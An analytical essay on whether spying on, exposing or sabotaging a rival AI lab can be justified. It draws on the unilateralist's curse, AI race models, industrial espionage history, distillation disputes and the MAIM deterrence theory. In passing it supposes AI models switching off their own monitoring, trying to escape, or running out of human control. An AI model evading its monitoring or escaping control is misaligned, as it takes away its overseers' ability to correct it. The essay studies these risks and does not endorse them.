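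Suppose a lab broke California's law by concealing a catastrophic risk, and officials ignored clear evidence of it. Someone who exposed the lab would be helping to enforce a rule that elected legislators made. But if the legislators had heard the same warnings and decided to permit the research, that person would be overruling them. They might have decided badly, but a government that disagrees with a campaigner hasn't necessarily failed in its duty. Regulators also often say nothing in public while they investigate, so an outsider may mistake a confidential inquiry for inaction.

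### The unilateralist's curse

A group whose members can each decide alone whether to act will act too often, even if all of them are well-meaning and fairly careful. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose that sabotaging a lab would do more harm than good, and that each of five groups has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that all five decide correctly is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one goes ahead. With ten groups, that chance rises to 65%. If each of *N* groups has a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one makes it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

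The groups' average opinion may be quite accurate, but the most enthusiastic group decides what happens. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. The curse also applies when any one of several actors can spoil a project, as with sabotage.

Many more than ten people, including much of a large AI lab's own staff, could secretly act against it. If 200 people each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly deciding to act, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. People's errors are not fully independent, though. If all five groups in the first example relied on the same false rumour, the chance that any of them acted would be closer to 10%, but several might then act at once.

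Bostrom and colleagues suggest that Joseph Rotblat may once have been such a unilateralist. In 1939 he realised that splitting uranium could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he told nobody. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists could discover the same thing. When war broke out, he decided that the risk of a German bomb justified telling his colleagues, which, on this account, started the British bomb project. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong.

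Its remedy is a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. They can start by sharing their evidence and reasoning, although people planning something secret may not know who else is considering it. Each can also ask what it would mean if they were the only one in favour. In one version of the model, if only one actor can make the choice, that actor should act on any estimate of the action's value above zero, but if four can, each should wait until their estimate is one standard deviation above zero.

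The paper's other remedy is to defer to the group: "comply in action, defy in thought". People can follow existing laws, hold a vote, or do what they think a vote would decide. If the five groups acted only when at least three of them agreed, the chance of the harmful sabotage would fall from 41% to less than 1%. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. A conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines the following February.

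But deferring to a group can also block necessary action. Suppose acting against the lab is necessary, but each of the five groups has only a 40% chance of recognising this. If they decide separately, there is a 92% chance that at least one acts, but the chance of action falls to 32% if they wait for a majority to agree.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Most people with access to the papers would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that a vote might properly include outsiders, and that we may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also admit that unilateral action may have done more good than harm historically, perhaps because people used to be too deferential. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply on a forum,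 emphasizes that admission.

The Ellsberg case is a better argument for disclosure than for sabotage. Ellsberg gave the public evidence and let people decide what to do about the war, whereas a saboteur who stops a lab's work makes the decision for everyone.

### Oracle's investigation of Microsoft's allies

In the model, everyone cares only about the common good. Competitors also have money at stake, as Oracle did when it investigated supporters of Microsoft. The US government and 19 states were suing Microsoft for abusing its monopoly, and several policy groups had sided with the company. Oracle, another large software company, hired a detective agency, Investigative Group International (IGI), to find out who was funding those groups. According to FreedomWorks' *Oracle Admits To Microsoft Probe*, the agency allegedly offered janitors $1,200 for a look at one trade group's rubbish.

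Oracle admitted in June 2000 that it had hired IGI. In its statement, Oracle (2000) said that Microsoft had secretly funded "front groups" that could have improperly influenced one of the most important antitrust cases in American history. Linux Today's *Ellison defends snooping on Microsoft as public service* reported that Larry Ellison, Oracle's chief executive, called the investigation a "civic duty" and joked that he was helping Microsoft with its "full disclosure problem".

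Oracle was at least partly right about the money. The president of the Independent Institute, one of the groups Oracle investigated, confirmed to Kleinbard (*Oracle CEO rips into Gates*, 2000) that Microsoft had funded the institute for two years. He denied that the institute did contract work, said the detectives had found nothing new, and refused to name its other donors.

Oracle would probably have benefited if the government had broken up Microsoft, and Oracle investigated only Microsoft's side. Microsoft answered that Oracle had itself funded or supported several groups that attacked Microsoft. An impartial investigator would have looked into both companies' payments. Self-interest can distort an inquiry even when its findings are all true, because it affects which questions people ask.

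It was also unclear who had approved what. Ellison accepted responsibility and said he had authorised the investigation and approved its budget, according to FreedomWorks' *Firm Oracle hired to investigate Microsoft tried to sift garbage*. Yet he claimed not to have heard of IGI until the day before his press conference, which the reporters there found very hard to believe. Oracle said it had insisted on legal methods without specifying them, and IGI said its work had been lawful. Before approving a search warrant, a judge would have wanted to know what the searchers planned to do.

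An AI lab that considers its competitor dangerous is in a similar position. If it mistakenly slows a harmless competitor, it may still gain customers, investors and staff, while the competitor suffers most of the harm. If it mistakenly leaves a dangerous one alone, it shares the resulting disaster with everyone else. It therefore has a commercial reason to believe the worst about its competitor, and its leaders may believe it sincerely. Musk and Zilis were in this position in 2018.

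Self-interest also makes the unilateralist's curse worse. If self-interest raised each group's chance of misjudging the sabotage from 10% to 30%, the chance that at least one of the five acted would rise from 41% to 83%. A majority vote would still reduce that to 16%, but only if the groups' errors were independent. Five labs that all wanted the market leader's customers might well make the same mistake.

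A competitor may be the first to notice a real danger, because few outsiders understand the technology as well. Its evidence should be considered, but someone who doesn't stand to profit should decide how to respond.

### Planning to stop other labs by force

Some people worried about AI have discussed a much more drastic step than spying, called a "pivotal act", which is a single action large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. In the usual example, a lab builds a very powerful AI and uses it to destroy the chips its competitors need. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, described this as burning all GPUs, the specialised chips labs use to train their models. He argued that milder measures would not prevent another lab from destroying the world soon afterwards.

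The AI researcher Andrew Critch replies in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) that even planning such an act does harm. Other labs would fear that the planner might destroy the world by mistake, and would hurry to carry out their own version first. The planner would also need employees willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. Its chief executive would then have to wonder whether one of them, with a different idea of the greater good, might slip out with a thumb drive and turn an AI against the company.

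This argument also applies to covert monitoring, though less strongly. A lab that asks its staff to deceive a competitor for humanity's sake is choosing people who might deceive their own managers for the same reason.

Critch still thinks humanity may need a drastic change of course, but would rather many institutions made it together. For example, states and companies might each build part of a system for shutting down computers that are running an AI out of human control. Yudkowsky objected that this only sounds less frightening because it is vague. Somebody would still have to monitor the world's computers and deal with countries that refused to take part. He is right that sharing the work doesn't remove the use of force, but it does give more people a chance to notice a mistake and refuse to go along with it.

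Another commenter pointed out that an action can be "safer" because it is less likely to *cause* a disaster, or because a disaster is less likely to *follow* it. When American regulators restricted Covid tests early in the pandemic, they reduced the harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. Similarly, a lab that refuses on principle to interfere with others avoids doing harm by interfering, but may still let a catastrophe happen. The commenter thought a pivotal act would very likely be necessary, and that making the subject taboo would leave people to improvise one at the last minute. A third participant put the chance that such an act would be the solution at only 2% to 5%.

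Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, also thinks people dismiss the subject too quickly, because they tend to imagine sabotage or terrorism. She lists many milder options, such as persuading researchers and funders to stop, warning the public, and agreeing on precautions. A lab could also slow others on its own by publishing less research that helps them. Societies have often held back valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace has no firm view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI is wise, but thinks the first guess should be "probably". Her argument makes it harder to defend doing nothing or to claim that covert action is the only alternative.

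Yudkowsky now argues for acting through governments. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he proposes a treaty that would keep the chips used for large AI systems in a limited number of data centres under international supervision. He admits that enforcing the treaty could require force, and he admits elsewhere that lawful force isn't always right. But people can foresee what a law will punish and avoid punishment by complying, whereas a lab can't know in advance what would make a secret saboteur leave it alone.

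## Whether watching a rival slows the race or speeds it up

Even a watcher with good evidence and proper authority could make things worse, because other labs would react. A lab might hurry if it discovered a rival close behind, or take more care if it discovered it was far ahead. Several researchers have built simple mathematical models of such races to work out which effect is larger.

### What rivals do when they know each other's strength

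*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

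Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, capability matters more than risk-taking, because dropping every precaution adds only one point to a team's score.

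Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each knows only its own; or each knows everyone's. For each, they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

For example, two teams might have full enmity (*e* = 1), a maximum capability of 2, and actual capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.9, because most of the rivals it could face would be weaker, and the chance of disaster is 10%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger one has to cut its safety level to 0.2 to be sure of staying ahead, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. At that level it scores 1.6, which the weaker team can't beat even with no precautions.

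The same knowledge makes an uneven race safer. If the teams' capabilities were 1.8 and 0.4, the stronger team would see that it could take every precaution and still win, so the risk would fall from 10% to zero. The table uses the paper's formulas to average the risk over all the capabilities two teams might have.

| Two teams | They know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
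| Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Half enmity, capabilities from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row. When skill matters a lot, knowing a rival's capability adds to the danger, because a team then cuts corners whenever its rival is close. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when the others are weak too. But in the last row, where the teams are less hostile and skill matters less, it is safer for a team to know both capabilities than to know only its own.

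*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the earlier model, in which the team with the highest score always wins. A team that is ahead by *d* points wins with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. A lead of 0.2 gives the leader a 60% chance of winning if *m* is 2, 77% if it is 6, and 98% if it is 20.

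For the values of enmity and capability they plot, rivals who know each other's capabilities run less risk than rivals who know only their own when *m* is below about 6, and more risk when it is above. At lower values of *m*, luck matters more and cutting corners only slightly improves the chance of winning, so finding a close rival causes less panic. As *m* grows without limit, their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues, so the two sets of results differ because of how much luck each allows.

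Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect early research to be less decisive, because nobody knows which ideas will work. Musk's confident forecast in 2018 that DeepMind would win was wrong, which suggests luck has mattered a good deal so far. Luck may matter less if labs automate their own research and a small lead grows quickly.

The risk also depends on the size of the gap between rivals. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that between very hostile rivals the shared risk can fall if the one behind catches up. A country far behind a bitter enemy may see a dangerous gamble as its only chance, but once it is nearly level it can wait.

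The missile gap supports the idea that ignorance can drive a race, but it also shows that accurate intelligence doesn't always stop one. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States built missiles so fast because it wrongly believed it was behind the Soviet Union. But it had learned the truth by 1961, when by their count it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and it still went on to have more than 1,000 by 1965. Accurate intelligence hadn't stopped the Manhattan Project either.

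Neither Armstrong's model nor Emery-Xu's includes spying, where one team knows both teams' capabilities and its rival doesn't realise this. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave spying to future research. In their terms, a lab that secretly learned its rival was close in capability would still have a reason to cut its own precautions, but the rival wouldn't respond until it noticed.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players in a game took more risks when they were losing, although they chose the unsafe option less often when the risk to themselves was high. A game can't reproduce the pressures inside a real lab, but the result suggests that secretly slowing a lab could make it less safe, because it may drop precautions to catch up.

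### When restraint depends on being seen

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development so that safety research could catch up. Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

In one model, safety research advances at a steady pace and each firm chooses how fast to develop AI. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, it risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. Each firm may hold back because it expects the other to start racing if it doesn't.

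Secrecy weakens this restraint. Suppose each firm sees the other's models only six months after they are built, and doing safety research halves a firm's speed. A firm that secretly starts racing can do six months of full-speed work while its rival does the equivalent of three. The rival can then race too, but can't easily close the gap.

If the risk of disaster is low enough, the firms race however quickly they see each other's work. If it is high enough, they can hold back even when they see that work after a long delay. At risks in between, they can keep holding back only if the delay is short, so both could gain by letting an outside evaluator report on their unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of METR, which tests the capabilities of AI models.

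A spy can also shorten the delay, but in this model a firm holds back because it expects its rival to find out if it cheats. Spying can't deter a firm that doesn't suspect it, so the other firm would only learn from the spy's report when to start racing.

Faster detection can also backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops can't start again, and its rival finds out only after a delay. If the delay is very long, neither firm may ever stop, because the first to stop would fall behind for too long. If the delay is shorter, each firm is tempted to wait until it sees the other stop. When the firms only partly trust each other, a small improvement in monitoring can therefore keep them from stopping early when they otherwise would have, while a larger improvement would lead them to stop early again.

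### What stolen knowledge does to each side

Some of the best evidence on what a thief gains comes from East Germany. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the records of the Stasi, the state security ministry, which logged 189,725 pieces of information with their dates, sources' code names, and keywords. They used the keywords to match each item to an industry, then tested whether industries that received more stolen information later closed more of their productivity gap with West Germany. They measured productivity as how much an industry produced from a given amount of labour and equipment.

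East Germany's spying helped its industry catch up with West Germany's. ITIF (2022), a Washington technology think tank, reports that an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information from spies narrowed the productivity gap by 7.3 percentage points. Without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German productivity would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War. For example, if East German industry had reached half the West German level with spying, it would have reached about 43% without it.

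Most of the benefit came from a few high-quality items, and industries already close to the West German level gained the most. If AI is similar, a stolen training method would help a strong competing lab most and a campaign group hardly at all. But theft can't replace research. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017), discussing a draft of the East German study, noted that the spying crowded out East Germany's own research and that Soviet thefts often led to technical dead ends.

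Theft can also slow its victim. Kao and Tadepalli (2026), in *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, studied publicly known cases of espionage against American companies from 1995 to 2024. China benefited in 80% of them. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by roughly 40% within five years. Companies showed no such fall when the attempted theft failed, which suggests that losing the secrets caused the damage.

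This is the best evidence that spying could slow a lab. However, the damage seems to have come from rivals using the secrets, which made the victim's technology less valuable. The damage was also concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research, whereas AI labs spend a great deal. Slowing a lab in this way would mean strengthening its competitors.

Worldwide exports in the affected industries fell by 10%, so the thieves' gains may not have made up for the victims' losses. Kao and Tadepalli are less confident in their figures for industries than in those for individual companies.

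### The spies who helped the Soviet Union build a bomb

Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the best-known theft of a dangerous technology, helped the Soviet Union catch up, and at least one of the spies wanted that outcome. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old communist physicist on the project, offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York in 1944. According to notes from Soviet intelligence files, he thought the Soviet Union was the only country that could be trusted with the bomb. Since other countries would have it anyway, he wanted the Soviets to keep up so that nobody could blackmail them at a peace conference.

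Klaus Fuchs was a communist too, but his reasons were less about the balance of power. He had fled to Britain from Nazi Germany, and the British sent him to work on the American project. In his 1950 confession he said that his father had taught him to follow his conscience, but that as a party activist he had come to put party discipline above it. He also took some money, telling his courier that he did so to prove his loyalty.

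Hall and Fuchs were the project's two most important spies. The Soviets received the design of the American plutonium bomb from two sources, which reassured them that it was not a trap, and they copied it for their first test on 29 August 1949. Historians disagree about how much time this saved:

- David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), estimated that the Soviets could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, a difference of two to three years.
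- Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord of a year or two.
- Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thought it an open question whether the spies saved any time at all, because Soviet scientists checked everything so laboriously. But they were spared a lot of uncertainty about what would work.

Even that certainty may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950. Some historians think he changed his mind partly because he expected his new bomb to keep the Americans out. Hall, by contrast, suggested in the 1990s that an American monopoly might have led to atomic war, perhaps with a bomb dropped on China, though he admitted that this was hypothetical.

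His reasoning would appeal to someone who fears that one AI lab will dominate the world, because giving its secrets to a competitor makes domination less likely. But someone who fears an accident would think the leak makes things much worse, because it gives another lab a dangerous technology. Armstrong and colleagues' formula gives a 42% chance of disaster with two teams and 67% with five, assuming full enmity, capabilities from 0 to 2, and that all teams know each other's capabilities. Musk's circle had both fears about DeepMind and never had to choose between them.

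A competing lab can speed itself up even if it steals a secret only to slow its rival. Its engineers must understand a training method to judge how dangerous it is, and once they understand it they can't forget it. They also learn which approaches work, so they know which of their own experiments to drop. A record of a rival's model trying to escape would be much less useful to them commercially.

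### The dispute over distillation

A lab can also learn from a rival's products by distillation, training its own model on the answers the rival's model gives. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* describes accusations of distillation that three American companies made in February 2026. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around its access restrictions. Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

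In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique at talks with the US in July, Reuters reported in November. Labs everywhere do use it, often to make smaller versions of their own models, but this defence doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

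Critics in the United States objected instead that the American labs had themselves trained on other people's work without permission. Musk called Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Just Security, arguing for sanctions, replied that copyright owners can sue American labs in American courts, and that the Chinese labs had deliberately evaded access controls.

Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure how much the copying helped. According to Reuters, one unnamed American official said Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Some research also suggests that distillation can weaken the limits the original developer put on dangerous uses, so copying may spread a model's abilities without its precautions.

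### Delaying only the leading lab

Suppose someone delays the leading lab by six months without helping any other lab. The leader would have reached some dangerous capability in month 12, and the second lab in month 14. The leader now gets there in month 18, but the second lab still gets there in month 14. The delay therefore sets back the frontier, meaning the most advanced AI that any lab has, by only two months.

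In general, the time gained is the length of the delay or the second lab's lag behind the leader, whichever is smaller. To gain the full six months, the watcher would have to slow every lab within six months of the leader. If the second lab also learns something from the stolen information, even the two-month gain can disappear.

| What happens | Leader arrives | Second lab arrives | Effect on the frontier |
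|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody interferes | Month 12 | Month 14 | None |
| Leader loses six months | Month 18 | Month 14 | Two months later |
| Leader loses six months, second lab gains one | Month 18 | Month 13 | One month later |
| Leader loses six months, second lab gains three | Month 18 | Month 11 | One month earlier |

The same limit applies between countries. Just Security says Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. If that gap still held, slowing every American lab by a year would gain only about seven months.

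These calculations could be too pessimistic, because they leave out any dependence of the trailing labs on the leader. If the second lab makes progress mainly by distilling the leader's models, delaying the leader will delay it too. The gain would then be more than two months, possibly close to six.

A watcher might also care more about who leads than about when the danger arrives. In the example, the second lab ends up four months ahead. That lead could be very valuable if the lab is much more careful than its rival and uses the time to work on safety. But it might use the time to extend its lead, and the lab it overtook might cut corners to catch up.

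If the second lab is the one watching, slowing the leader is part of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies two priorities of people who want their side to win: not slowing their own work, and trying to slow their competitors. A lab that secretly slowed its rival while continuing at full speed would be following both. The paper, which is mainly concerned with states, argues that racing is in nobody's interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race as well.

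### If the target finds out

A lab that discovered a spy might tighten its secrecy, publish less safety research and start to distrust its own safety staff. There is some evidence of tighter secrecy at AI labs, but the other two reactions are conjecture.

After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic introduced tools to detect suspicious patterns of use and checked some types of accounts more carefully. It also began developing ways to make its models' answers less useful to copy. De Freitas's complaint about visitors to DeepMind suggests that researchers can also come to resent outsiders they have let in.

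Evidence from other industries suggests companies may react less to theft than one would expect. Kao and Tadepalli looked for signs that American companies shared less knowledge after a theft, and found little. The victims didn't patent less relative to their research spending or collaborate less with foreign inventors. They didn't leave the Chinese market or hire fewer Chinese graduates with advanced technical degrees. They hardly mentioned the thefts to investors.

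AI labs that had just lost secrets could still publish less safety research, because it often describes how a model works or how the lab trained it. They would have less reason to hold it back if the spy had taken only commercial plans. Kao and Tadepalli give some reason to doubt that labs would cut back, but they measured patents and business decisions, not safety papers, and almost none of the thieves they studied would have claimed to be protecting the public.

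Governments have reacted to spying by suspecting whole groups of people. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage. By 2021 it had brought more than 70 cases. Kao and Tadepalli cite a study that found 88% of the people charged with grant fraud were of Chinese heritage. Critics said the campaign discouraged legitimate scientific work. Prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an MIT professor, in January 2022, and the department ended the initiative the next month.

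Such suspicion can backfire. In the 1950s the United States accused Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket engineer, of disloyalty without proving it, then deported him to China, where he went on to build missiles.

Discovering a spy can also make cooperation harder. In 1946 the public learned that Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, had passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. The researchers Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe have suggested that the revelation may have reduced the chance of putting nuclear weapons under international control. Such discoveries don't always have this effect, since governments generally assume that others are spying on them, and AI labs may already assume the same. Discovering a spy from a trusted partner would probably be more of a shock.

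Safety staff might suffer most if the spy claimed to be acting for humanity. Managers would know that safety staff shared the spy's fears, and might keep them away from sensitive projects. The people most likely to recognise a dangerous model would then be less likely to see it and less able to warn anyone.

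## What can be done with the information

Someone who learns something alarming by monitoring a rival lab could warn the lab privately, report it to a regulator, publish the evidence, sue, hire away key staff or sabotage the work. A private warning takes the least evidence to justify, and sabotage takes the most.

### Warning the lab or telling a regulator

Someone who hears that a rival's model has been switching off its own monitoring can tell the rival. Even an unconfirmed rumour is worth passing on, since no rules of evidence apply and the lab can check its own records. But a detailed warning can expose its source. If only six engineers knew about the incident, the lab can narrow its search to them. The warning also slows the work only if the lab's leaders believe it, and they may not believe a competitor who would profit from a pause.

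In April 1941, British codebreakers read German orders moving tank divisions towards the Soviet border. Winston Churchill wanted to warn Stalin but could not admit that Britain was reading German codes, so he attributed the news to "a trusted agent". Stalin, who suspected Britain of trying to drag him into its war, discounted this warning and many others before Germany invaded in June.

A regulator needs specific details to investigate, such as a date and the name of a model. It may keep the informant's name confidential, though the details can still identify them. If the regulator obtains the lab's files using its own powers, it no longer needs to rely on the tip. California's frontier AI law lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the law doesn't let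 the state stop a lab from training a model, so a report would slow the work only if the lab responded or another authority intervened.

American officials can often use stolen papers if they had no part in the theft. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private detectives drilled open a dismissed manager's safes, and his papers ended up with the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let the department keep them. If an official had asked the detectives to do it, the constitutional limits on government searches would have applied. Secret recordings are less useful because the Wiretap Act bars courts and regulators from admitting an illegally recorded conversation or any evidence derived from it. A bug in a meeting room could therefore make evidence that investigators find later inadmissible.

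### Going public or going to court

Publishing the information requires evidence that strangers can assess, usually documents. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally intercepted phone call on a matter of public concern, because he had no part in the interception. The ruling does not protect the person who intercepts the call.

Documents can expose a source as easily as details can. In 2017 journalists showed US officials a copy of a secret report to check that it was genuine. Creases suggested that somebody had printed the report, and six people had. One of them, Reality Winner, had emailed the news outlet from her work computer, and she went to prison.

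A damaging story can slow a lab by alarming its investors, its staff or a legislature. If it includes technical details, though, it may help every other lab.

Someone who sues the lab must normally show that it broke the law and injured them in particular. Fear of a future catastrophe will rarely be enough, so suing is mostly an option for competitors, employees, injured customers and governments. A judge can order the lab to hand over documents and stop some of its work while the case continues. But the lab's lawyers can ask how the plaintiff learned what they know, and a judge may exclude improperly obtained documents or even dismiss the case.

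Waymo, the driverless-car company that grew out of Google, had a legitimate explanation for how it learned about Uber's design when it sued Uber in 2017. It said a supplier had accidentally copied it on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's own. The judge barred Anthony Levandowski, the engineer accused of taking Waymo's files, from Uber's work on laser sensors, and Uber soon fired him. Uber settled in 2018 for shares worth about $245 million, but kept developing driverless cars until it sold that business in 2020.

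### Evidence that nobody can use

A watcher who got the information from a spy has no such innocent explanation. If they hide the source, other people have little reason to believe the claim. In the earlier example, a single report raised the watcher's estimate of the danger from 10% to 31%. If the watcher is a competing lab and passes the claim to a regulator without revealing the source, the regulator might think a competitor would make such an accusation in 80% of the cases where the danger is real and in 60% of the cases where it isn't. Among 1,000 such labs, 100 of them dangerous, the regulator would expect 80 true accusations and 540 false ones, so its estimate would rise only from 10% to 13%.

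Revealing the source may make the claim more believable, but it can also discredit the accuser. In early 2012 Peter Gleick, an American climate scientist, received an anonymous memo about the Heartland Institute, a think tank that disputes mainstream climate science. To check it, he posed as a Heartland board member and got the institute to email him internal documents. He then sent them anonymously to journalists and others. The documents named donors and described a plan for school lessons casting doubt on climate science. Within a week Gleick had confessed and apologised, and much of the coverage was about him, partly because he had been chairing a scientific society's task force on ethics. Heartland called the original memo a forgery. The documents still had some effect, since General Motors' charitable foundation stopped giving Heartland money that March.

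One solution is to treat the secret as a lead and look for the same facts in a source that is less embarrassing to disclose. In January 1917 Britain intercepted a telegram in which the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance against the United States. Britain wanted Washington to see it, but the message had travelled over American diplomatic cables, and Britain could not admit to reading that traffic. It obtained another copy from the telegraph office in Mexico City and passed that copy off as its source. Many Americans still suspected a forgery until Zimmermann confirmed that he had sent the telegram.

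A watcher could use a secret report to decide which tests to run on a lab's public models, or which questions to ask its executives. If a careful search for public evidence finds nothing, the watcher has some reason to doubt the source.

### Acting without convincing anyone

Hiring away a lab's staff or sabotaging its work doesn't require anyone else to believe the evidence, so these options may tempt watchers whose evidence nobody has checked.

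Hiring a rival's researchers takes little secret information, since published papers show who does important work. A spy might also learn who is unhappy or underpaid. Recruiting them rarely exposes the source, and it is usually lawful if the recruiter doesn't seek the rival's secrets. But the recruits bring their skills to the new employer, whose own AI work may then speed up. An employer that only wanted to slow a rival could pay them to work on something harmless. In the summer of 2025, Meta hired a group of OpenAI researchers, reportedly with enormous pay offers, to work on its own superintelligence project. OpenAI's research chief told staff that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home". OpenAI still released GPT-5 that August.

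Sabotage would require near certainty that the lab was dangerous, that the damage would stop the dangerous part of its work, and that no other lab would take its place. It is a serious crime and could expose the source, because investigators would ask who knew enough to choose the target. It could also damage the systems that keep a dangerous model under control. Some strategists think that governments will threaten sabotage to hold their rivals back, but a secret saboteur can't make demands.

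### The theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper predicted that states would sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world with superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. It called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Unlike that doctrine, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of stopping a project before it succeeds.

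The theory assumes that a country that had superintelligence to itself could overpower all the others, perhaps even by defeating their nuclear deterrents, or could lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. It also assumes that rivals would foresee this and be able to stop it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that they could stop it because large data centres are hard to hide or bury, chip supplies are fragile, and most labs have poor security.

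Espionage comes first because a state has to distinguish a dangerous project from a data centre that runs ordinary chatbots. The clearest danger sign in the theory is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. A state that detected this could start with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and physically attack data centres only as a last resort. Starting with milder actions gives the target a chance to negotiate and shows how seriously the attacker takes the matter.

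Hendrycks and his co-authors present MAIM as a description of how states will behave and as a threat meant to make attacks unnecessary, not as a call to attack anyone. They want states to talk about their limits, build data centres away from cities and eventually accept inspections. But Hendrycks and Khoja support sabotage in at least one case, writing that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a rival had a huge fleet of AIs autonomously designing the next generation.

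Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China will do enough damage to delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are personal judgments, but they show how a theory that depends on several fairly plausible steps can still probably be wrong.

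### Can states see enough to make MAIM work?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold, writing for AI Frontiers, an online magazine that Hendrycks edits, thinks states will both miss real threats and react to false ones. He argues that progress is hard to infer from chips, and that a lab might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival's spies understood what they were seeing. A government that feared this might attack on weak evidence, and its rival, expecting an attack, might strike first.

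Arnold also doubts that intelligence agencies can watch enough places. At least a dozen American labs were developing frontier models when he wrote in 2025, some across several sites. Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate because of their close ties to the state. Either government could spread false information to make its progress look slower than it is.

Nuclear weapons were easier to detect than superintelligence would be. When the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive traces on paper filters, and no comparable method exists for detecting superintelligence. Even then, some senior American officials refused to believe the Soviets had tested a bomb until they saw further intelligence, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point.

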